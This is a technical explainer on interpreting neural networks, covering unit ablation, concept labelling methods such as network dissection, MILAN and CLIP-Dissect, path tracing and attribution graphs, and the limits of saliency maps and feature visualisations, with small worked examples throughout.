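Removing units one at a time can hide a unit's importance if another unit has the same effect on the output. Suppose an output is min(1, u1 + u2) and both units have an activation of 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes some of the conflicting results about selective units to this kind of redundancy.

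Removing units in groups avoids part of the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average after five removals and by more than 40% after ten, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes similar experiments with groups of face-selective units, in which stronger responses were associated with larger drops in recognition when the group was removed (a correlation of −0.61). Silencing the face units in the first five layers also weakened the sixth layer's response to faces.

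The effect of "removing" a unit also depends on the value it is fixed at. Morcos and colleagues compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average activation, and the average did more harm in their CIFAR-10 networks. This may be because a ReLU unit is often at zero anyway, while a constant average everywhere in the map is unusual. Removing a unit is therefore a comparison with a baseline, just as covering part of a photograph is.

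If performance drops sharply when a selective unit is ablated, that trained network relies on the unit, but another network may do the same task differently. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training, and it concludes that networks don't have to learn selective units to do well. Less selective networks even coped better with natural corruptions of the images.

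### Why one label can mislead

Network dissection keeps only the top-scoring label, so it can misdescribe a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things. A unit that fires on both dogs and car windows can end up labelled just "dog", which Oikarinen and colleagues treat as too narrow a label. A label can also be too broad, as when a unit that fires only on flying birds is labelled "bird".

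Many units can also match the same concept. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, counts 95 dog units in a VGG network trained on ImageNet, 91 of them in the last convolutional layer. These units might detect different breeds, poses or parts, which the label "dog" doesn't distinguish. In the same layer, 193 of the 512 units match no concept. Dissection also bases its labels only on high activations. The chapter shows a unit whose value before ReLU is high for wheels and strongly negative for something like eyes.

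One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units. Take four units and six things to recognise, with each thing activating a different pair:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

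A unit in the next layer can detect a lamp by computing max(0, a1 + a2 − 1), which is 1 for a lamp and 0 for each of the other five things. The code works when only one thing is present. But a lamp and a door together activate all four units, so the next layer detects all six things. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

Every unit in this layer is polysemantic, so none detects only lamps. Unit 1 responds to lamps, beds and cars, and dissection would give it whichever of those three labels scored highest. If that label were "lamp", an experimenter might check it by setting the unit to zero. The network would then miss lamps, beds and cars, but an experimenter who tested only lamps would see the expected damage and accept the wrong label.

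### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, keep the IoU score but allow labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion ways to chain three of them with AND, OR and AND NOT, so they use a beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Combine each of the ten with every concept, score the results and again keep the ten best.
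3. Repeat until the formulas contain ten concepts.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" used logical formulas that combine concepts to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU, which measures the overlap between where a unit activates and where its label applies, rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula for that unit included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, and reached 0.17.

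Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated things. The rest had learned something coherent, though the formula did not always make this obvious. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" was detecting vertical rails, for which the data set had no label. A program that counted unrelated words would have misclassified this unit as polysemantic.

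Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, so some of the increase may come from fitting chance patterns in the images. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on different images from those used to find it, which is especially important after such a large search. Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a faster beam search that first estimates each formula's IoU and calculates the exact value only while the estimates are still high enough to enter the beam. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) still describes exhaustive search as infeasible in most of the usual settings.

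A unit with a clear label doesn't necessarily help the network answer correctly. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher on images that activated the better-explained units (r = 0.31). Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. In that network, accuracy tended to be lower when the better-explained units activated (r = −0.60). One unit pushed the answer towards "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. Its formula was simple because the unit had learned a shortcut. Mu and Andreas used such formulas to write sentences and paste together images that changed the networks' answers in predictable ways. This tests a unit's label and its effect on the output without removing the unit.

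### Labels in ordinary language

"Grass near animals" is hard to write with AND and OR, because the two things are in different places. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase instead. They showed people the most active regions for about 20,000 units from seven networks and collected three descriptions of each unit. From these they trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to use the description d for a set of regions E, and another to estimate how common d is for units in general. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

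log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

The second term favours specific phrases. Suppose "grass" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.1 and 0.001. "Grass" scores higher on the first term alone. With both terms, "grass" scores −1.15 and "grass near animals" −0.92, so MILAN picks the longer phrase.

The team compared MILAN's output with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On an ImageNet-trained AlexNet that was not used to train MILAN, MILAN scored 0.38, against 0.24 for network dissection and 0.01 for compositional explanations. The compositional formulas could be correct and still score low, because a chain of ANDs and ORs hardly resembles an English phrase, and the formulas drew on a smaller vocabulary than dissection did in this comparison. MILAN's mistakes included calling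 brass instruments noodle dishes, missing the cupcakes in a unit for dog faces and cupcakes, and giving vague phrases such as "similar color patterns".

MILAN's descriptions also helped repair a classifier trained on images in which text happened to correlate with certain classes. Deleting the units that responded to text made the classifier more robust.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs neither outlined images nor human descriptions of units. It relies on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers. The procedure has three steps:

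1. For every image i and every candidate label j, multiply the two lists from CLIP element by element and add up the products. The result, P_ij = I_i · T_j, is high when the label fits the image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and average the unit's activation map, which gives one number per image.
3. Choose the label whose column of P is most similar to the unit's activations.

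The main advantage of this method is that it works with any set of images and any list of words, and the unit doesn't need an activation map. *CoSy* (2024) notes that compositional explanations, by contrast, need segmentation masks and mainly suit convolutional units. However, the averaging in step 2 discards position. If lamps usually stand on tables, a table unit and a lamp unit will have similar averages, and only their activation maps would show the difference. CLIP's errors also end up in the labels.

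### Testing the label itself

These methods always return some label, so the label needs a test of its own. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for testing labels, and their results support IoU and correlation. They explain that many other scores fail because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 images and a label fits those 10 and 10 others. The label's accuracy is 99.9%, but its IoU is only 0.5. Almost every score could detect a label that was too broad when the concept covered more than 10% of the inputs.

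The choice of test images can make even a good scoring method unreliable. Correlation failed the check for overly broad labels when half of the sample came from the unit's highest activations, a common way to save effort. Testing a label on pictures generated from it can miss that the label is too narrow. A unit for all cats will fire on every generated picture of a black cat, so the label "black cat" looks correct.

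Correlation scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, at separating right labels from wrong ones on units whose correct label was already known. IoU scored 0.81, and the share of top images that fit the label scored 0.67.

Recent work on language models adds a control for the stimuli. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) examines units of a model that writes computer code. To find units for Python's "for" loop, he compares real loops with text in which the word "for" appears in a comment or a string. A unit that responds equally to both is responding to the word rather than the loop. He also shuffles the examples between the two groups at random, and interprets the real difference only if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. For images, the equivalent would be to compare dogs on grass with grass alone.

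### Units or learned features

If a layer stores six things in four units, it may be better to look for the six things directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It rewrites a layer's list of activations, a, as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection:

a ≈ b + Σ_j f_j d_j

Each d_j is a learned pattern across the units, f_j is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises the error in reconstructing a and the sum of the f_j, so that most f_j are zero for any one input. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would learn the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) for lamps, and a single f_j would represent lamps alone. Learned features became popular because they address problems with interpreting units: mixed meanings, thresholds without a clear unit of measurement, and results that did not carry over from one study to the next.

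Wilam takes no side on whether units or an autoencoder's patterns are better to read, but he lists the advantages of units. Researchers can read units without training another model first. A unit is part of the network itself, so a researcher can remove it, and can repeat the same reading on other inputs or at another stage of training. With an autoencoder, the results also depend on how many patterns it has, how strong the penalty is, and how much of the activation it fails to reconstruct.

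Learned features need labels too, and in one respect they are harder to label reliably, because they are designed to fire rarely and the weak scores fail on rare activations. Oikarinen and colleagues list two well-known studies of sparse autoencoders that judged their labels by rank correlation on a sample weighted towards high activations, a score that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. Features may still be the better choice for a large language model, where polysemantic units are a serious obstacle. For an image classifier with a few hundred units in its last convolutional layer, it makes sense to start with the units and train an autoencoder if too many of them have no coherent label.

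### A checklist for accepting a label

1. Score the label by correlation or IoU on images that played no part in choosing it, and sample them without favouring high activations.
2. Shuffle the labels among the images and repeat the search. The real score should be clearly higher than the best shuffled one.
3. Look at images that contain the concept but leave the unit inactive, and at images that activate the unit without containing the concept. The first kind suggests that the label is too broad, the second that it is too narrow.
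4. Try adding a second and third concept with OR. If the score rises and the concepts have nothing visible in common, record the unit as polysemantic.
5. Test likely companions separately, such as grass without dogs.
6. Before removing the unit, write down which classes should suffer. Then set it to zero, and separately to its average, and compare the damage to each class with the damage from removing random units.
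7. If little happens, remove it together with the other units that have the same label before concluding that the network doesn't use it.

If a unit passes the first five steps, it fires on trees. It must also pass the last two steps to show that the network uses it to recognise forests.

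## Tracing routes from input to output through the units

We can't learn where a unit's signal comes from, or which later units carry it on, from the unit's label or the effect of removing it. In the small network at (2, 1), the active units are h1 and h2, but listing them doesn't show that x1 feeds both, that h1 raises the output or that h2 lowers it.

A path is one chain of connected units from the input to the output, and a pathway is a set of paths, or sub-network. The small network has six paths, because each of its two inputs feeds all three units. A network for handwritten digits with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 128 units each has 784 × 128³, or about 1.6 billion, paths to each output, so any drawing of them has to leave out nearly all of them.

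Joining up the most active units in each layer is a poor way to trace a route. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) searched for the units that carry the most information about a prediction, and some of these were not among the most active for that class. Two networks can also reach similar answers by different routes. The paper compared two networks that tell even digits from odd ones, one of which had first learned to name the digits. Their predictions and feature-based explanations were similar, but in the last layer, the network that had learned the digits' names grouped the images much more clearly by digit.

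### Keeping the fewest units that preserve the output

One approach is to remove as much of the network as possible without changing its answer, and to treat whatever is left as the route. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, do this with a method called distillation-guided routing. It gives each convolutional unit a gate, a number λ of zero or more that multiplies the unit's activation. For a single image, an optimiser adjusts the gates to make this total as small as possible:

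L(original output, gated output) + γ × Σ λ

L measures how far the gated network's output is from the original network's, and γ sets how strongly the method favours small gates. Units whose gates stay well above zero are the critical nodes, and the routing paths run through them. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) adds that the critical nodes must be given meanings before such paths can serve as explanations.

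*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method removes about 87% of VGG-16 and keeps the prediction intact.

But the gates can preserve the output without preserving the way the network computed it. In the small network at (2, 1), a gate of 2/3 on h1 and gates of zero on the other units give 3 × 2/3 = 2, the correct output. The penalty is the sum of the gates, which is 2/3 here, compared with 2 if h1 and h2 were left untouched. The optimiser would therefore drop h2, even though the network can't compute a minimum without it.

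Another objection, from Khakzar and colleagues, is that removing an active unit changes the totals in the next layer, which can switch on units that were off for the original image. If we remove x1 from the small network, for example, the total at h3 rises from −1 to 1. The reduced network can then produce the right answer using units that were off when the full network produced it.

The researchers wrote a greedy algorithm to show how badly this can fail. It estimates each unit's effect on the output, removes the active unit with the smallest effect, and repeats, but never removes an inactive unit. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10% of the units remained, and about 69% of those had been inactive in the full network. Because they designed the algorithm to fail, this figure shows only that the objective allows such solutions.

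For distillation-guided routing itself, the figure was about 8% when every gate started at 1, a value Wang and colleagues had used without discussing the choice. When the gates started at random values, the pathways differed much more from the units that had been active. With the original starting value, the pathways overlapped considerably with those chosen by contribution, which may be why Wang and colleagues found them meaningful. So the method can work, but partly because of a starting value that its objective doesn't require.

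Vu and colleagues point out, more generally, that the paths come from a modified network, so the original network may not reach its predictions in the same way.

### Keeping the units with the largest contributions

Khakzar and colleagues instead score the units in the unmodified network and keep those with the highest scores. They use two formulas for the contribution c of a unit with activation a:

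c = |a × ∂S/∂a|

c = a × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂a dα, with the gradient taken at activation αa

The formula with the absolute value uses the gradient to estimate how much the output would change if the unit were set to zero, and it needs only one run of the network. The formula with the integral applies integrated gradients to units instead of pixels, with a baseline of zero and 50 steps. Both give inactive units a contribution of zero, so neither can select them.

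At (2, 1), the absolute formula gives 3, 1 and 0 for h1, h2 and h3, while the integral gives 3, −1 and 0. Anyone who ranks units by the integral therefore has to decide whether a strongly negative unit belongs in the pathway.

*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* shows what may go wrong if it doesn't.

This 2018 paper keeps, for each class, only the few units in the higher layers that contribute significantly to it. The reduced networks had 90% fewer units in those layers and still accepted 98.6% of the images of their class, but also 11.0% of the other images. With ten equally common classes, about half of the accepted images would belong to other classes. This may be because some of the discarded units would have lowered the score for those images.

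A pathway chosen by contribution can also produce a saliency map, which Khakzar and colleagues call the pathway gradient:

1. Choose the units with the largest contributions for the image.
2. Replace every other unit with a constant equal to its activation on that image.
3. Take the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which now flows only through the chosen units.

Freezing the other units keeps the output the same at that image. It also makes the approximation locally linear, so within some distance of the image, the output is an exact weighted sum of the pixels. This holds because every chosen unit has a positive total z, and a small enough change to the image leaves them all switched on. A unit switches off at a distance of |z| / ‖∂z/∂x‖, and the smallest of these distances is the radius of the linear region.

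In the small network, that distance is 3/√2, or about 2.1, for h1 and 1/√2, or about 0.7, for h2. If we keep both units, the pathway gradient is (0, 2), the same as the ordinary gradient. If we keep only h1, the approximation is x1 + x2 − 1. It is linear over a wider region, but its gradient is (1, 1), so the map omits the influence of h2. The proof guarantees that a linear region exists, but it doesn't establish how large the region is in a real network or how many units to keep.

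The maps did well in tests. They changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the weights of a ResNet-50. In the remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-10, where lower scores are better, applying the integral formula to units scored 0.574, compared with 0.741 for integrated gradients on pixels and 0.584 for Grad-CAM. Smoothing the map lowered the score to 0.524, but this test is known to favour smooth maps. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that units work better than pixels because a unit responds to a group of related pixels, while a single pixel rarely matters on its own.

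They also take these results as evidence for the pathways, but this evidence is indirect, because a map can be good even if the pathway isn't the route the network actually uses. As a more direct check, they generated an image that maximised the response of a network restricted to 2% of its units. For a photograph of figs, pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while most pathways found by pruning produced something like noise. This check relies on judging a few pictures by eye.

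### Scoring whole paths

Both approaches choose units and then assume that the route runs through the connections between them. They don't measure how much each connection carries. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score each path as a whole. For a path that starts at input x_i and passes through units a_1, a_2 and so on up to a_n, the score is

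C = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂a_n) × … × (∂a_2/∂a_1) × (∂a_1/∂x_i) × (x_i − x′_i) dα

Each fraction is the effect of one unit on the next, and the integral runs along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, as in integrated gradients. In a ReLU network, the result is the change in the input multiplied by all the weights along the path and by the share of the line on which every unit in the path is switched on.

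In the small network, h1 and h2 are on along the whole line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and h3 is always off. The four paths through h1 and h2 therefore score:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → S | 2 × 1 × 1 | +2 |
| x2 → h1 → S | 1 × 1 × 1 | +1 |
| x1 → h2 → S | 2 × 1 × (−1) | −2 |
| x2 → h2 → S | 1 × (−1) × (−1) | +1 |

The scores add up to 2, the output. Adding them by input gives 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, matching integrated gradients. The individual paths show that x1 gets 0 because one path from it raises the output by 2 and the other lowers it by 2. Adding the scores by unit gives 3 for h1 and −1 for h2, as before.

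The totals always agree because of the chain rule. To get the gradient of the output with respect to an input, we multiply the effects along each path from that input and add up the products. The path scores therefore split each input's integrated gradient into parts, and the integrated gradients add up to the change in the output from its baseline value. Liu and colleagues use the term hierarchical completeness to mean that the group totals add up to this same change however we divide the paths into groups. They acknowledge that the formula for a single path is equivalent to one that Lu and colleagues published in 2020. Liu and colleagues add the rule for combining paths and a way to search for the strongest ones.

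The scores still depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), only x1 changes, and its paths through h1, h2 and h3 score +2, −1 and +1. h3 now contributes although it is inactive at (2, 1), because it was active at the baseline and switching it off raised the output.

### Searching for the strongest paths

With billions of paths, computing every score is impractical. Liu and colleagues find the k paths with the largest absolute scores like this:

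1. Work backwards from the output and record, for each unit and each point on the line, the strongest effect that any continuation from there could have.
2. Use these values to calculate an upper limit on the score of any path that starts at each input.
3. Take the partial path with the highest limit, extend it by one unit in every possible way, and calculate new limits. Once a path is complete, use its actual score.
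4. When a complete path has a score at least as high as every remaining limit, record it as the next strongest. Continue until there are k paths.

In the small network, the limit is 2 for paths from x1 and 1 for paths from x2. Extending x1 gives two paths with scores of +2 and −2, so the search can return both without checking any paths from x2.

On a laptop, the search took 11 minutes to find the strongest 100,000 of about 10²⁸ paths in a network with 12 hidden layers. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested, but no proof rules out much slower searches on other networks. Memory is a more immediate limit. The 12-layer search used up to 80 GB, and for GPT-2 small, an early language model, storing the effects between one pair of layers would take 2.5 TB.

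The strongest paths account for a large part of the output. In a digit network with three hidden layers, fewer than 0.1% of the paths covered half of the output. Covering the same share took about 1% of the connections or nearly 10% of the units in a layer. Units still give a shorter description, because 0.1% of the network's 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million paths, whereas 10% of a layer is about 13 units. For a readable drawing, it is usually better to group the paths, for example by convolutional unit.

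### Strong paths that cancel

An active unit can contribute almost nothing, either because the paths leading from it are all weak or because they are strong but cancel out. In the first hidden layer of the digit network, Liu and colleagues looked at a unit that was active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". That unit has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths through the next two layers to the score.

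The paths were strong, but their positive and negative totals almost cancelled. Each total was similar in size to the totals for other digits, where the unit had a large net effect. Adding up the paths by unit in the next layer hid much of this cancellation. Some of those units had a net effect near zero because strong positive and negative paths through them cancelled, and others because their paths were weak.

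The researchers picked this unit because it was often active and usually important, yet sometimes had no effect, so it is not typical. But they also compared all 128 units in the layer, across every combination of digit shown and digit scored, by dividing the total size of the positive and negative contributions by the net contribution. This ratio was roughly three times as high for whole paths as for the connections leaving each unit, and three networks trained from different random weights gave nearly the same results. In a model of the mouse retina, the total size of the positive and negative contributions was 6.2 times the net output for the median cell.

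The choice of baseline had little effect on the cancellation. With a black, grey, white or average image as the baseline, the positive and negative totals for the selected unit stayed similar, though the net contribution varied. On a few images, nearly all the paths changed sign between two baselines. The unit was weakly active on those images, and its activation lay between its values at the two baselines, so it rose from one and fell from the other.

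Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It had too many paths to score individually, so they grouped the paths by whether they passed through one of the 12 attention heads (parallel attention steps) in each of two layers or bypassed them through skip connections. On 50 photographs of pill bottles, paths through a head in both layers contributed little overall, but this small total again included positive and negative parts. The patterns varied between photographs, sometimes reversing sign, and the researchers don't claim to know what they mean.

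How much of the output went through the heads depended on the choice of layers. For layers 1 and 10, nearly all of it bypassed the heads in both layers, but for layers 1 and 5, a large share went through the heads in layer 5. A picture of routes through two layers therefore can't represent the whole network.

### Drawing the routes for a whole class

A path score for one photograph may not hold for others of the same class. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive tool that combines all the training images of a class into one drawing. For InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, the drawing has a row for each of the network's nine main layers.

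Each node is a convolutional unit. For every image, the program takes the highest value in each unit's activation map and records the top units in each layer, stopping when they account for 3% of the layer's total. A node's size is the number of images for which the program recorded that unit.

Each edge joins a unit to one in the next layer. A convolutional unit adds up one filtered map from each unit in the previous layer, and the highest value in each map measures the influence of the unit it came from. For every image, the program records the five strongest influences on each receiving unit. An edge's thickness shows the number of images in which its influence was among those five. The program then uses PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to find the units that are both frequently active and well connected.

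The graph for "tench", a kind of fish, contains a unit that responds to hands holding a fish, and units for scales, people and fish feed into it. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network's prediction depends on this unit. The graph makes that a good guess but can't establish it, because its nodes and edges don't use the class score. A unit that lowers the score for "tench" could also be large and well connected. In the small network, x1 → h2 would be a strong edge into an active unit, and the drawing wouldn't show that h2 reduces the output.

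A diagram that combines results from many images can show routes that don't occur in any single image. Suppose unit A strongly influences B in 50 photographs, and B strongly influences C in 50 different ones. The diagram then shows a chain from A to C, although the two links never occurred in the same photograph. *PathFinder* (2022) draws typical decision paths as bands in a Sankey diagram, with each band's width showing how much flows along it, and uses these paths to find inputs that follow an unusual one.

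### Attribution graphs for language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces routes through a language model's learned features instead of its polysemantic units. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token for one prompt.

Besides its attention step, each transformer layer has a block of ordinary units called an MLP. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs from features that are mostly zero. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives the replacement model. Its units are easier to label, and a feature can affect a much later layer directly instead of through a long chain of copies.

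The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible output tokens and the errors. An edge from a node s to a node t has the value

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all the direct connections from s to t. The edges into a feature add up to its total before the activation rule, just as x1 and x2 contribute 2 and 1 to the total at h1. To make this addition exact, the researchers hold the attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps fixed at their values for that prompt.

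In one example, the prompt was the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and an N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main routes, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for the first letter of each word, to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, an effect that a graph with fixed attention can't show.

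The replacement model only approximates the original. The largest version built for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text.

In an individual graph, an error node adds back the missing part of each MLP output. This makes the outputs match the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. An error node has no incoming edges, so a route traced back to one stops there without an explanation.

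The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. In the paper's simplified diagrams, similar features are also grouped by hand. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

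### Comparing a traced route with an intervention

All of these routes are predictions about what would happen if someone changed the network. Path patching tests the prediction for one path. It gives that path the value it would have had at the baseline, while every other path keeps its original value. Here is the result for all six paths of the small network at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0):

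| Path | Contribution | Fall in S after patching this path alone |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 | +2 | +2 |
| x2 → h1 | +1 | +1 |
| x1 → h2 | −2 | −1 |
| x2 → h2 | +1 | +1 |
| x1 → h3 | 0 | +1 |
| x2 → h3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 4 |

Patching x1 → h2 raises the output by only 1, because h2 reaches zero and can't go lower. Patching x1 → h3 lowers the output by 1, although the path contributes zero. At (2, 1), x1 keeps h3 switched off, and without x1 the unit switches on and reduces S. An inactive unit can therefore be part of the reason for an output, which qualifies the view of Khakzar and colleagues that such units contribute nothing.

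The effect of patching a path also depends on whether the others have been patched. Liu and colleagues use the function a + b − ab, where one path from a and one from b meet in the product. Patching either path first removes the whole product, and patching the other then changes nothing. Complete Path Contribution gives each path −ab/2, the average of the two cases. The contribution doesn't always equal the average exactly, but the example shows why a single patching result can't be a path's only correct score.

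In the digit network, the two approaches agreed closely. Liu and colleagues took the 100 strongest paths from their selected unit and patched each one in 3,001 situations, most of them with a random selection of the layer's other units set to baseline. The differences between contribution and patching effect were much smaller than many of the differences between situations. Patching all the unit's positive paths together, or all its negative ones, also changed the output by about as much as their contributions predicted. This supports the finding that strong paths were cancelling each other out, at least in a small network where the researchers could test it.

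Intervening on paths has the same two problems as covering pixels or removing single units. It can cause activations unlike those the network normally produces, and redundancy can hide the effect of a change. In language models, for example, other attention heads often compensate when researchers remove one.

Attribution graphs have to be tested by intervening in the original model, because the replacement model might work differently. Ameisen and colleagues change the original model's activations in the direction of a feature and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally agree qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations. Researchers can compute these graphs and run interventions with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations,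 including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

For an image classifier, a practical test is to group the strongest paths by convolutional unit, write down how much the class score should change without them, and then patch the whole group. Patching an equally large group of randomly chosen paths gives a comparison. If both groups lower the score by the same amount, the paths in the drawing affect the score no more than random ones, even if the drawing looks clear.

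## What two-dimensional pictures keep and lose

Each point in a printed picture has only two coordinates and a colour, so the picture has to leave out most of a network's activity. Heat maps, synthesised images and scatter plots each leave out something different.

### Heat maps

The original saliency maps give each pixel a single brightness, which Simonyan and colleagues set to the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels. A pixel that would raise the score by becoming redder can therefore look the same as one that would lower it by becoming bluer. It is easy to restore the sign by drawing positive and negative values in different colours, and the colour channels by drawing a separate map for each.

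Interactions between pixels are harder to recover. For example, the functions f = x1 × x2 and g = x1 + x2 of two pixels both have gradient (1, 1) at the point (1, 1). Setting either pixel to zero lowers either function by 1, so the occlusion maps are also the same. But the pixels interact only in f. Setting both to zero reveals this, because f falls by 1 and g by 2. A 224×224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so in practice one can test only a few pairs of regions. A pixel can also be dark on the map because strong paths from it through the network cancel out.

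Enlarging an activation map to cover a photograph, as network dissection does, adds detail that nobody measured. When one of AlexNet's 13×13 maps covers a whole photograph, there are about 305 pixels for each measured value. Drawing the 169 cells as plain squares avoids the added detail, but each value still depends on an area of the photograph much larger than its cell, so a bright square doesn't mark the exact region that activated the unit.

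### Class images and feature visualisation

For their class images, the synthetic pictures of each class, Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image I that makes this expression as large as possible:

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimiser could often keep raising the score by making the pixels more extreme. For the linear score S = 3·x1 − x2 with λ = 0.5, the best image satisfies 3 − x1 = 0 and −1 − x2 = 0, so it is (3, −1), the same as the list of weights. Doubling λ halves both values but leaves the pattern unchanged.

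A deep network has no single list of weights to show as a picture, so Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image that scored highly for a given class. The search finds only a local optimum, which can depend on the starting image. They had trained the network on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so they added that average back at the end. Each resulting picture combined different aspects of the class's appearance, which makes it hard to tell which of them the network needs together.

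Feature visualisation applies the same idea to units inside the network, usually by maximising a unit's average activation over its map. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show a dog with a tennis ball, they don't reveal which of the two it responds to, but a synthesised image might. However, that image shows only what activates the unit most strongly, and showing a channel's strongest negative response takes a second image. *Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 channels in nine layers of Inception V1. Showing both images and eight photographs for each channel would take more than 50,000 pictures.

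Plain maximisation tends to produce noise, so researchers add constraints. They shift, rotate and rescale the image during the search, penalise fine-grained patterns, or use an image generator to keep the result realistic. These constraints make the picture easier to read but also influence what appears in it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that when researchers use a generator, it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

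Görgün and colleagues also found that existing methods produce repetitive patterns on newer networks, including vision transformers. Their method matches a synthetic image to real ones rather than maximising the unit's activation. It collects real images that activate the unit, records how the activations in several earlier layers are distributed, and adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. For internal units, it weights each activation by its relevance to the target unit. For example, a unit for birds' beaks often fires on photographs that contain grass, and the weighting keeps the grass out of the synthetic image.

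They report that people found these images easier to understand than those from earlier methods. But the method starts from real images, so it also matters whether the synthetic picture is more useful than those real images.

Even a clear picture of a feature may depend on the stage of processing at which it is made. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualised sparse-autoencoder features in a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. One feature's activity peaked three times during this process. Its visualisations clearly showed a human figure at two of the peaks but were plain at the third. Strengthening the feature during image generation mostly produced uniform grey-blue pictures, so this test could not confirm what the feature does.

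### Testing synthesised images on people

If a feature visualisation explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict what else activates the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit of Inception V1 and asked them which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. Without reference images, participants' accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance.

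| Experiment | Synthetic references | Photographs as references |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 people | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, 23 people, same presentation | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, a single reference image | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images helped, but ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit helped more. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that looked especially interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

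Photographs may have had an advantage here because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because people want explanations of how a network handles them. A more serious limit is that the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's response range. Telling a strong response from a moderate one would probably be harder.

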